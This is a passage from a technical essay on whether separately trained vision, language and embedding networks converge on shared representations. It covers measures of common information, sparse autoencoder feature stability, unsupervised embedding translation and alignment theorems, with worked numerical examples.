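where P(a,b) is the probability of finding a and b close together. It is positive for things that occur together more often than chance would predict, such as dogs and leads. Given enough data and a suitable network, training should lead to vectors whose inner products equal these values plus the constant.

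Suppose that every event has exactly one picture and one description, and that no two events share a picture or a description. Two pictures then occur together exactly as often as the two matching descriptions. The PMI values are therefore the same for both kinds of data, so a vision network and a language network trained separately learn the same inner products, apart from the constant.

Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. They counted how often pairs of colours occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and measured the distances between language models' representations of colour words. Both methods arranged the colours roughly as people perceive them.

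The argument depends on the one-to-one assumption, as *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also points out. Under this assumption, each image in the graph of possible pairs is joined to a single caption, and each caption to a single image. Every component is one line, and K, I and C all equal the entropy of Z. So the argument assumes that everything is already exactly shared, and shows that certain networks would learn it. It does not establish what is shared when observations lose information.

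Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that the argument strictly holds only for one-to-one observations and fails for lossy or random ones. For example, a description can't fully convey the experience of a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to convey a belief in freedom of speech with a picture. They suggest that in such cases the mutual information between the two signals, together with the networks' capacity, would cap the alignment, though this may or may not matter in practice.

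Lossy and random observations have very different effects on whether two systems share definite labels. Suppose a caption is always right but coarse, with "car" for both sedans and SUVs, as at the road junction. The caption is then a function of the image, so the label is perfectly shared, and K, I and C all equal the caption's entropy. The representations still differ because the PMI tables no longer match. A vision network can learn that SUVs appear near mountains more often than sedans do, while the language model has only one vector for "car".

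When some captions are wrong, K drops to zero, but the mutual information may hardly change. A cap based on mutual information would then stay almost the same even though no exactly shared function remains.

### A caption that is wrong one time in a hundred

Suppose a collection has 11 captioned photographs of each of 100 animals. 99% of the captions name the animal shown, and the rest name one of the other 99 at random. The vision network groups the photographs perfectly by animal, and the language model groups the captions perfectly by name.

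The neighbour score would be about 0.97, six times the best score that Huh and colleagues measured. The mutual information is 6.50 of the 6.64 bits needed to identify the animal, and C lies between these two figures. But K is zero, because any animal can occur with any name.

Two networks can also have a low neighbour score even though they share a function exactly. If they agree exactly on whether a picture was taken indoors, half of the pictures were, and they have nothing else in common, then K is 1 bit, but their neighbour score with 1,024 pairs is only 0.02. So neither a high score nor a low one settles whether two networks share a function exactly.

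Losing the exact function adds little error in the animal example. If the label is the animal in the photograph, its mediation error is zero, and its only deterministic redundancy error is the 0.15 bits of uncertainty about the animal that remain given the caption. A constant would have an error of 6.50 bits.

### Training that provably finds the shared part

Several theorems specify when training recovers what two views share. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, study networks that learn to give two related inputs similar vectors, with a further term that stops all the vectors from becoming the same. (JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture.) They prove that separately trained vision and language networks learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if three conditions hold:

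- Each observation determines the state of the world that it came from.
- The related inputs connect the same states in both kinds of data.
- The training objective has only one solution, apart from rotations.

In a more realistic version, each observation also contains private details, such as a caption's wording or a photograph's viewpoint, which are independent of the state and of each other. The observations then have the same structure as the two strings that begin with the same bits, so K, I and C are again equal. The theorem still assumes exact sharing, but it shows which training inputs lead a network to the shared part. If the related inputs are two captions of one image, the network learns the scene, which is all they have in common. Two fragments of one caption also share the author's wording, and the network may use some of its dimensions for that.

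In experiments with captions of Flickr photographs, the scene explained 80% of the representation after training on pairs of captions, 66% after training on fragments, and 61% after ordinary next-word prediction. A text network with 109 million parameters, trained on several descriptions of each of 940 million web images, reached a neighbour score of 0.184 on the Wikipedia test. The best language model tested, with 72 billion parameters, reached 0.154. The choice of training pairs can evidently matter more than size, though 0.184 is still far below the maximum of 1.

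Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that a caption covers only part of a photograph. In their theory, the resulting misalignment is at most proportional to the difference between the two tables of related states, divided by a gap that measures how clearly the learned directions stand out from the rest.

*Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) covers data from different kinds of sensors, such as cameras and microphones, each with its own private factors. Under assumptions about how the data are generated, contrastive training recovers the shared factors as a block, which means it identifies the shared information but may leave the individual factors mixed together.

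Neither result requires knowing the shared factors beforehand. But recovering the factors behind each view differs from making the views agree. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero show this in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* using a world of independent Gaussian variables, such as an object's position and speed. Two views, such as successive video frames, show slightly different values of these variables, with correlation ρ. An unknown process scrambles the values into pixels. The network has to give the two views similar vectors while keeping the overall distribution of vectors Gaussian.

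They prove that the best such network recovers the variables up to a rotation. The proof uses the fact that a polynomial of degree s has correlation ρˢ between the two views, which is also why K was zero for the thermometers. Any nonlinear distortion therefore lowers the correlation, so only a linear function reaches the maximum. If training comes close to the optimum, the recovered variables are close to the true ones. For other distributions in the class of worlds they consider, a linear solution is no longer guaranteed.

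Each view's vector is computed deterministically from that view, and both views use the same coordinates, but K is zero because the values in those coordinates are only correlated. At ρ = 0.99, they typically differ by 0.14 standard deviations. One would still have to round them to get a label that usually matches, as with the thermometers.

### Separating shared from private information

Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2022), in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, built a network that searches for shared information directly. It has one encoder for each view. Each encoder produces a probability distribution for a common latent and another for a private one, and a decoder reconstructs each view from the common latent and that view's private one. Training penalizes three things:

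- errors in the reconstruction
- the KL divergence between the two encoders' distributions for the common latent
- information stored in either kind of latent, with a higher price for the private one

The difference in penalty favors putting shared information in the common latent. The divergence penalty keeps private information out, because the other encoder could not reproduce it.

If the networks can represent any function, the ideal solution recovers the randomized version of K mentioned earlier. Kleinman and colleagues note that when the two encoders' distributions match exactly, their mean can be computed deterministically from either view. They also show that if each view is an invertible function of independent factors, some shared and some private, the shared factors contain all the common information.

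They tested the method on pairs of synthetic images. In one set, the two images showed the same scene but had independent colours for the floor, the walls and the object. In another, a shape appeared at independent positions in the two images. In both cases, the network placed the independent factors in the private latents and the rest in the common one.

These images satisfy the theory's assumptions, but captions with errors do not. In the example with the animals, requiring the encoders to match exactly would force the common latent to carry no information. In practice, Kleinman and colleagues use a penalty with a finite weight, which allows some disagreement. Suppose each encoder gives the animal in its own view a probability of 99% and spreads the rest evenly. The divergence is then about 13 bits for a wrong caption and zero for a right one, or 0.13 bits on average, and the common latent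 carries 6.5 bits about each view. Whether training keeps this latent depends on the weights in the training objective, so the result on noisy data reflects a choice of how much disagreement to accept and is not an estimate of K.

In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar division inside six existing CLIP-type models. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ordinary sparse autoencoders tend to produce separate features for images and text, so they added a small reward for features that respond alike to an image and its caption. In the resulting dictionaries, the features active for both kinds of input accounted for all of the alignment. Removing the other features closed the gap between the regions that images and captions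 occupy, without harming performance.

On artificial data with known features, the added reward raised the accuracy of the recovered features from 0.29 to 0.52 when the two views shared some features, and had no effect when they shared none. So the reward does not seem to produce false shared features. But CLIP-type models are trained on matched images and captions, so finding shared features in them is not evidence that separately trained networks converge.

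### How far coarse labels go

The strongest convergence claim that fits this evidence is that separately trained networks approximately share some coarse labels. Each network would determine such a label nearly all the time, and the two networks would rarely disagree.

The best support comes from tests by Koepke and colleagues on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They generated long captions for the photographs, ranked the distances between all pairs of items in each network, and correlated the rankings. When they averaged the items in each class, the correlation between vision and language was 0.79, compared with at least 0.94 between two vision networks. For individual images, the vision-language correlation was 0.75 when they kept only the three strongest directions in each representation and 0.55 when they kept all of them.

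Language models agree closely with one another on the order within a class, so this finer structure is not noise. Missing detail in the captions does not seem to fully explain the mismatch between vision and language, since captions longer than 100 to 250 words brought little further improvement. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that no linear map can align existing vision and language representations. They attribute the mismatch to the data and expect it to persist at any scale.

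A coarse label has a lower total error than a finer one only if the caption carries little information about the details within each group. With random captioning errors, merging the 100 animals into two equal groups cuts the caption's remaining uncertainty from 0.15 to 0.05 bits, but leaves 5.5 bits of dependence unexplained. If a wrong caption instead always names a close relative within the same group of ten, the group is an exactly shared label and K is 3.3 bits. The group still leaves 3.2 bits unexplained, while the individual animal has a total error of only 0.11 bits.

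Neighbour scores cannot show whether two networks both represent a concept, because the networks may represent it and still arrange their inputs differently. Koepke and colleagues describe a vision network that matches a car with others in the same pose, while a language model matches the car's caption with captions that name the same model of car. The matches differ, but the vision network may still represent the model of car in a readable form.

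Matching tests come closer to measuring agreement on a label. Balestriero and LeCun fitted a rotation between a vision network and a text network on 30,000 image–caption pairs. The correct caption ranked first among 1,000 for 46% of new images. On a dataset with 100 classes, they found a rotation without using any pairs, and the correct class was among the top five 64% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Imperfect rotations cause some of the errors, so these figures may understate what the networks share, but they are still far below the 99% agreement that would make a label definite for most purposes.

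## Networks given the same input

A photograph and its caption each leave out something the other contains, which limits what two networks can share. This limit doesn't apply when two language models read the same sentence. After training, each model's activations are a deterministic function of the sentence, unless someone adds noise. If each model also gives different sentences different activations, either model's activations identify the sentence exactly. K, I and C then all equal the entropy of the input, their maximum, whatever the models have learned.

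### Four pictures

Suppose two networks receive the same picture, chosen from four equally likely ones, and each turns it into a single number. Network A has learned to tell cats from dogs. Network B is untrained, so its numbers are arbitrary.

| Picture | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Black cat | 1 | 1 |
| White cat | 2 | 9 |
| Black dog | 9 | 10 |
| White dog | 10 | 2 |

Each of A's numbers occurs with exactly one of B's, so the graph of possible pairs has four components and K is 2 bits. But the networks arrange the pictures very differently. No picture has the same nearest neighbour in both. For example, the black cat's nearest neighbour is the white cat in A and the white dog in B. Separating cats from dogs takes one cut-off in A and three in B.

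*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a standard decoder-only transformer almost surely gives every prompt a different final state. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their states is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the model's weights. Unless such a function is zero everywhere, randomly drawn weights have probability zero of making it zero. Some weights do separate the prompts, so the function is not zero everywhere. Gradient descent cannot move randomly drawn weights to values that make the function zero, so the theorem covers trained models as well as untrained ones. Nikolaou and colleagues also made billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same state. Two prompts can still end up with the same state if someone rounds the activations coarsely or gives two words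 identical vectors.

Researchers who tried to track how much information each layer keeps about the input ran into the same problem. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that in deterministic networks with common activation functions, this quantity is infinite for continuous inputs and a constant that does not depend on the weights for discrete inputs.

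The variable the two networks share is the input itself, which is a perfect deterministic natural latent but useless as a concept. Coarser labels have large errors. For example, if the input is one of a million equally likely texts, K is about 20 bits. If those texts are divided evenly into a thousand topics, both networks can determine a text's topic exactly, but the topic leaves about 10 of the 20 bits unexplained.

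So two such networks do not share more information as they converge. They can converge on which inputs lie close together, how simple a rule can read off a concept, and whether a concept has its own feature. K, I and C stay the same under any one-to-one relabeling of the activations, so they cannot measure any of these properties.

### Discarding information and adding noise

K falls when the networks merge inputs or when their activations become noisy. The table shows some variations on the four pictures, in bits.

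| What the networks do | K | I |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep everything | 2 | 2 |
| A keeps only the animal, B keeps everything | 1 | 1 |
| A keeps only the animal, B keeps only the colour | 0 | 0 |
| A merges the two cats, B merges the white cat with the black dog | 0.81 | 1 |
| Both keep everything, but B's number is wrong 1% of the time | 0 | 1.90 |

In the fourth row, A does not distinguish the two cats, and B does not distinguish the white cat from the black dog. The only label both can compute is whether the picture shows the white dog. That label leaves 0.19 bits unexplained, even though neither network is noisy. In the last row, a wrong number is equally likely to belong to any of the other three pictures, so K drops to zero, as it did with the occasional wrong caption.

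Noise also makes the arrangement of the inputs matter. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every number in the first table. We can still name the animal from A's number more than 99.9% of the time, because the cats are far from the dogs. We can name it from B's number only 69% of the time, which leaves about 0.84 bits of uncertainty. If the noise were a hundredth as large, we could again name the animal almost perfectly from either number.

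### Translating embeddings without matched texts

A text-embedding model turns a passage into a vector, placing passages with similar meanings close together. If two such models both keep all the information in a passage, some function translates each model's vectors into the other's, even if the models are untrained. It is much less obvious that anyone could find this function without ever seeing both models' vectors for the same passage.

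Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated vectors between models with a method called vec2vec. They trained each translator on vectors from two models, using a million passages for each model and no passage in common. At the same time, they trained other networks to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and trained the translator to produce vectors that those networks would misclassify. Further penalties applied when a vector translated there and back did not return to its starting point, or when translation changed the inner products between vectors.

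To test a translator, Jha and colleagues took 8,192 new passages at a time and checked whether the real vector closest to each translation came from the same passage. For pairs of models built on different base networks, 82% to 100% of translations matched, depending on the pair, while almost no vectors matched without translation. Comparisons among the three models built on BERT, an older language model, are weaker evidence because their vectors matched at least 99% of the time without translation.

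The method was less reliable outside these conditions. On medical records, the same translators matched 1% to 60% of passages between models with different base networks. For translations to or from CLIP, which learned partly from images, the figure ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. Removing either the inner-product penalty or the round-trip penalty from one translator reduced its accuracy from 91% to zero.

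The translator has no matched passages to work from, so it must rely on the shapes of the two collections of vectors, which can be misleading. In the example of the four pictures, both networks use the numbers 1, 2, 9 and 10. A translator that leaves every number unchanged would match the two collections perfectly, preserve all distances and recover every number after a round trip, but it would mistranslate three of the four pictures.

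*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Boutin and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in aligning features from vision models. Matching the overall distributions did not reliably match individual images, and a successful round trip was a poor guide to whether the alignment was right. Matched examples for as little as 0.1% of the data were enough to restore the alignment. Since vec2vec succeeds on ordinary text, the embedding models it aligns must arrange passages similarly enough, and irregularly enough, for shape to identify most of the matches.

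### Features that depend on the random seed

Two networks could arrange their inputs the same way and still differ in which features stand out. Researchers can test this with sparse autoencoders. Many researchers hoped that the dictionary a sparse autoencoder learns would list the features a model uses.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same model, with the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They then matched the features of each pair one to one to maximize their average similarity. A feature counted as shared if its encoder direction (which detects it) and its decoder direction (which reconstructs it) both had the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, the autoencoders shared 42% of 32,768 features in Pythia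 160M, a small language model, and 30% of 131,000 in Llama 3 8B. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of features appeared in only one of them. Many of the unmatched features were still easy to interpret.

A feature with no match in the other dictionary may still be recoverable from that dictionary's features in combination. One map might give positions by distance north and east, and another by distance north-east and north-west. No axis on one map matches an axis on the other, but either pair of coordinates determines the position. Similarly, if the second autoencoder reconstructs the activations well, its features together nearly determine whether a feature in the first is active. The deterministic redundancy errors are then small, even without a matching feature.

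*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared 96 sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. Judged by decoder direction alone, about 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The unstable features changed from run to run but lay in nearly the same lower-dimensional subspace of activation space. In an artificial dataset where 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane, the autoencoders consistently recovered the other 80 but not those 20. The unstable features in GPT-2 contributed little to the reconstruction. However, the reconstructions explained only about 89% of the variance, so some weak features could be missing from another autoencoder's dictionary altogether.

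Training sparse autoencoders on more data makes more of their features match, but they can perform similarly even when few features do. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared sparse autoencoders trained on small samples of a language model's activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features met a strict matching standard after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Yet the autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million. It was also about as good at representing a given concept with a single feature, so the two autoencoders could represent the same concept even though few of their features matched.

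There is also evidence for a common core of features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation is a sum of a few directions from one fixed dictionary, and that all combinations of features occur. They prove that any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features. For example, a vocabulary with one word for "tree beside a pavement" would need a second word, "no pavement", to describe a tree in a field.

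The theory predicts that small sparse autoencoders should find the most common features and that larger ones should keep them. In two large embedding models, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of around 4,000 features reappeared in all five larger dictionaries, which had up to 131,072 features. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. These results are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries overlap less. Common features seem more likely than rare ones to recur across training runs.

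Researchers can also build a shared dictionary deliberately. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a single sparse autoencoder trained on activations from four language models, after adapters mapped the activations into one space. Each input activated 32 features, about 24 of which were the same for any two models. A fifth model, not used to train the autoencoder, did equally well. The models can therefore use one dictionary once someone has aligned them, which is a weaker result than finding the same dictionary in each model separately.

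### Similar outputs, different arrangements

In one broad class of models, which includes ordinary language models, two networks that make identical predictions also have the same internal arrangement. These models score each possible output by the inner product of a vector for the input and a vector for the output. If two of them give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors span the whole space, an invertible linear map turns one model's input vectors into the other's.

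Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can make nearly identical predictions without having similar representations. In their construction, one model's inputs form clusters around a circle, with each cluster close to the output vector for its label. A second model has the same clusters and output vectors in a different order around the circle. Both models label every input correctly. Lengthening the output vectors makes both models more confident and their predictions converge, but the order of the clusters stays the same. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a measure of linear similarity with a maximum of 1 never exceeded 0.001. The two agents who disagreed about a broken channel also had very different latents despite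 a low KL divergence.

The same shuffling occurred in image classifiers that Nielsen and colleagues trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. In one classifier, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships; in another, they lay between the cars and the horses. These two classifiers had almost the same test loss, but their linear similarity was only 0.55. The KL divergence between their predictions was about 1.1, so the pair illustrates the shuffling but not the extreme case in the theorem.

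A stricter measure of the distance between two networks' predictions also accounts for how the probabilities of very unlikely labels vary. This distance does limit how different the networks' representations can be, but the guarantee was too loose to apply to the image classifiers. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks made predictions that were closer to each other by this measure, and their representations were more similar.

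Two networks can therefore share a label without sharing an arrangement. In the construction, the label's neighbours differ between the networks, but both networks determine the label almost perfectly, so it is a definite concept that they share.

### A case where training selects one arrangement

*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) gives an example of two networks whose representations converge perfectly. Both are deep linear networks, which multiply the input by a series of weight matrices with no nonlinear steps. The networks may differ in width and depth, and they learn to predict the same noisy labels from different views of the data. Each view is an invertible linear transformation of the same input, so both networks receive the same information. The theorem concerns only which representation they learn.

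Most solutions that minimize the prediction error are not aligned. We can multiply one layer by any invertible matrix and the next layer by its inverse, which changes the representation between them but leaves the output the same. Ziyin and Chuang argue that stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of data, selects among these solutions by favouring those with small gradients.

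To see how, scale one hidden unit's incoming weights by e^λ and its outgoing weights by e^(−λ). If a and b are the average squared gradients for the two sets of weights before scaling, their total afterwards is

a e^(−2λ) + b e^(2λ).

This expression has a single minimum, where e^(4λ) = a/b and the two terms are equal. Applying the same argument to all mixtures of hidden units determines the representation up to a rotation and an overall scale. The result does not depend on which view the network received, so every layer of one network matches every layer of the other.

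Ziyin and Chuang list several ways alignment can fail. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, balances the sizes of the weights instead of their gradients, which makes the hidden layers depend on the view. If training takes infinitely small steps without random batches, traces of the starting weights never disappear. Networks can also stop at a poor solution, or fail to settle into the aligned one because it is too sharp for the step size. Alignment also fails if each view has its own extra features that affect the labels, or if the two networks learn differently transformed versions of the same labels, though Ziyin and Chuang had not yet tested this last prediction. The proof also requires prediction errors that are independent of the input, which is a strong assumption for real data. It shows that training can select a common arrangement, but not that it usually does.

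### Randomness in training and randomness in a concept

In Ziyin and Chuang's theorem, training on random batches leads different networks to the same representation. Sparse autoencoders that start from different random weights learn different features. In both cases, the randomness affects which function the network learns. Once training ends, the function is fixed, so the same input always produces the same value.

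A latent's private randomness is drawn again for every input, so Wyner's hidden bit for a noisy observation remains uncertain even to someone who knows both observations and the exact rule for drawing the bit. If a feature appears in only one training run, anyone who has that trained network can still compute it from the input without this uncertainty.

Suppose a coin toss before training decides whether a network marks cats with 1 and dogs with 0, or the reverse. If we pool the results of many training runs without recording the tosses, the mark provides no information about the animal, even though it identifies the animal perfectly within each run. Seed-dependent features therefore do not show that shared concepts have to be random. Two networks may also have learned different features even if every feature is deterministic.

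The prompt determines a language model's next-word probabilities, although sampling a word from them adds randomness to the output. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that these probabilities, too, almost surely differ for every prompt.

### Measuring the errors on activations

None of these experiments measures mediation or redundancy errors. To measure them usefully, one has to give the networks different evidence. For example, X could be network A's activations on the first half of a document and Y network B's activations on the second half. A candidate label Γ might be the document's topic or whether a particular feature is active anywhere in it.

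The redundancy errors are the easier ones to measure. We can train one classifier to predict Γ from X and another to predict it from Y, then test both on new documents. A classifier's average log loss in bits is never below the true conditional entropy, apart from sampling error. If both losses are 0.05 bits, the deterministic redundancy errors add up to at most 0.1 bits. A high loss is harder to interpret, because a better classifier might have a lower one. For a randomized latent, we would train one classifier on X alone and another on both X and Y. The difference between their losses estimates the stochastic redundancy error.

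To check the mediation error, we can take documents with the same value of Γ and shuffle their second halves. If Γ explains all the dependence between X and Y, no classifier can distinguish the shuffled pairs from the real ones. A classifier that succeeds on new documents shows that some dependence remains, but a classifier may also fail because it is too weak. The test can therefore reject a label but cannot prove that it mediates. Kleinman and colleagues face a similar limit with their autoencoder, since practical estimators of mutual information often give only a lower bound.

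Multiplying the activations by continuously distributed random noise, as in Gaussian dropout, is one way to avoid infinite mutual information, according to *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023). Ordinary dropout, which only switches off random units, leaves the mutual information infinite for continuous inputs. Other researchers have sorted activations into bins, but the results can depend heavily on bin size. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) shows that bins wider than the gaps within a class but narrower than the gaps between classes make a network appear to keep only the class, and that still wider bins make it appear to keep almost nothing. Anyone comparing two networks with either method should therefore repeat the measurement at several noise levels or bin sizes, and each time compare the label's total error with the errors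 of a constant and of a copy of one network's binned activations.
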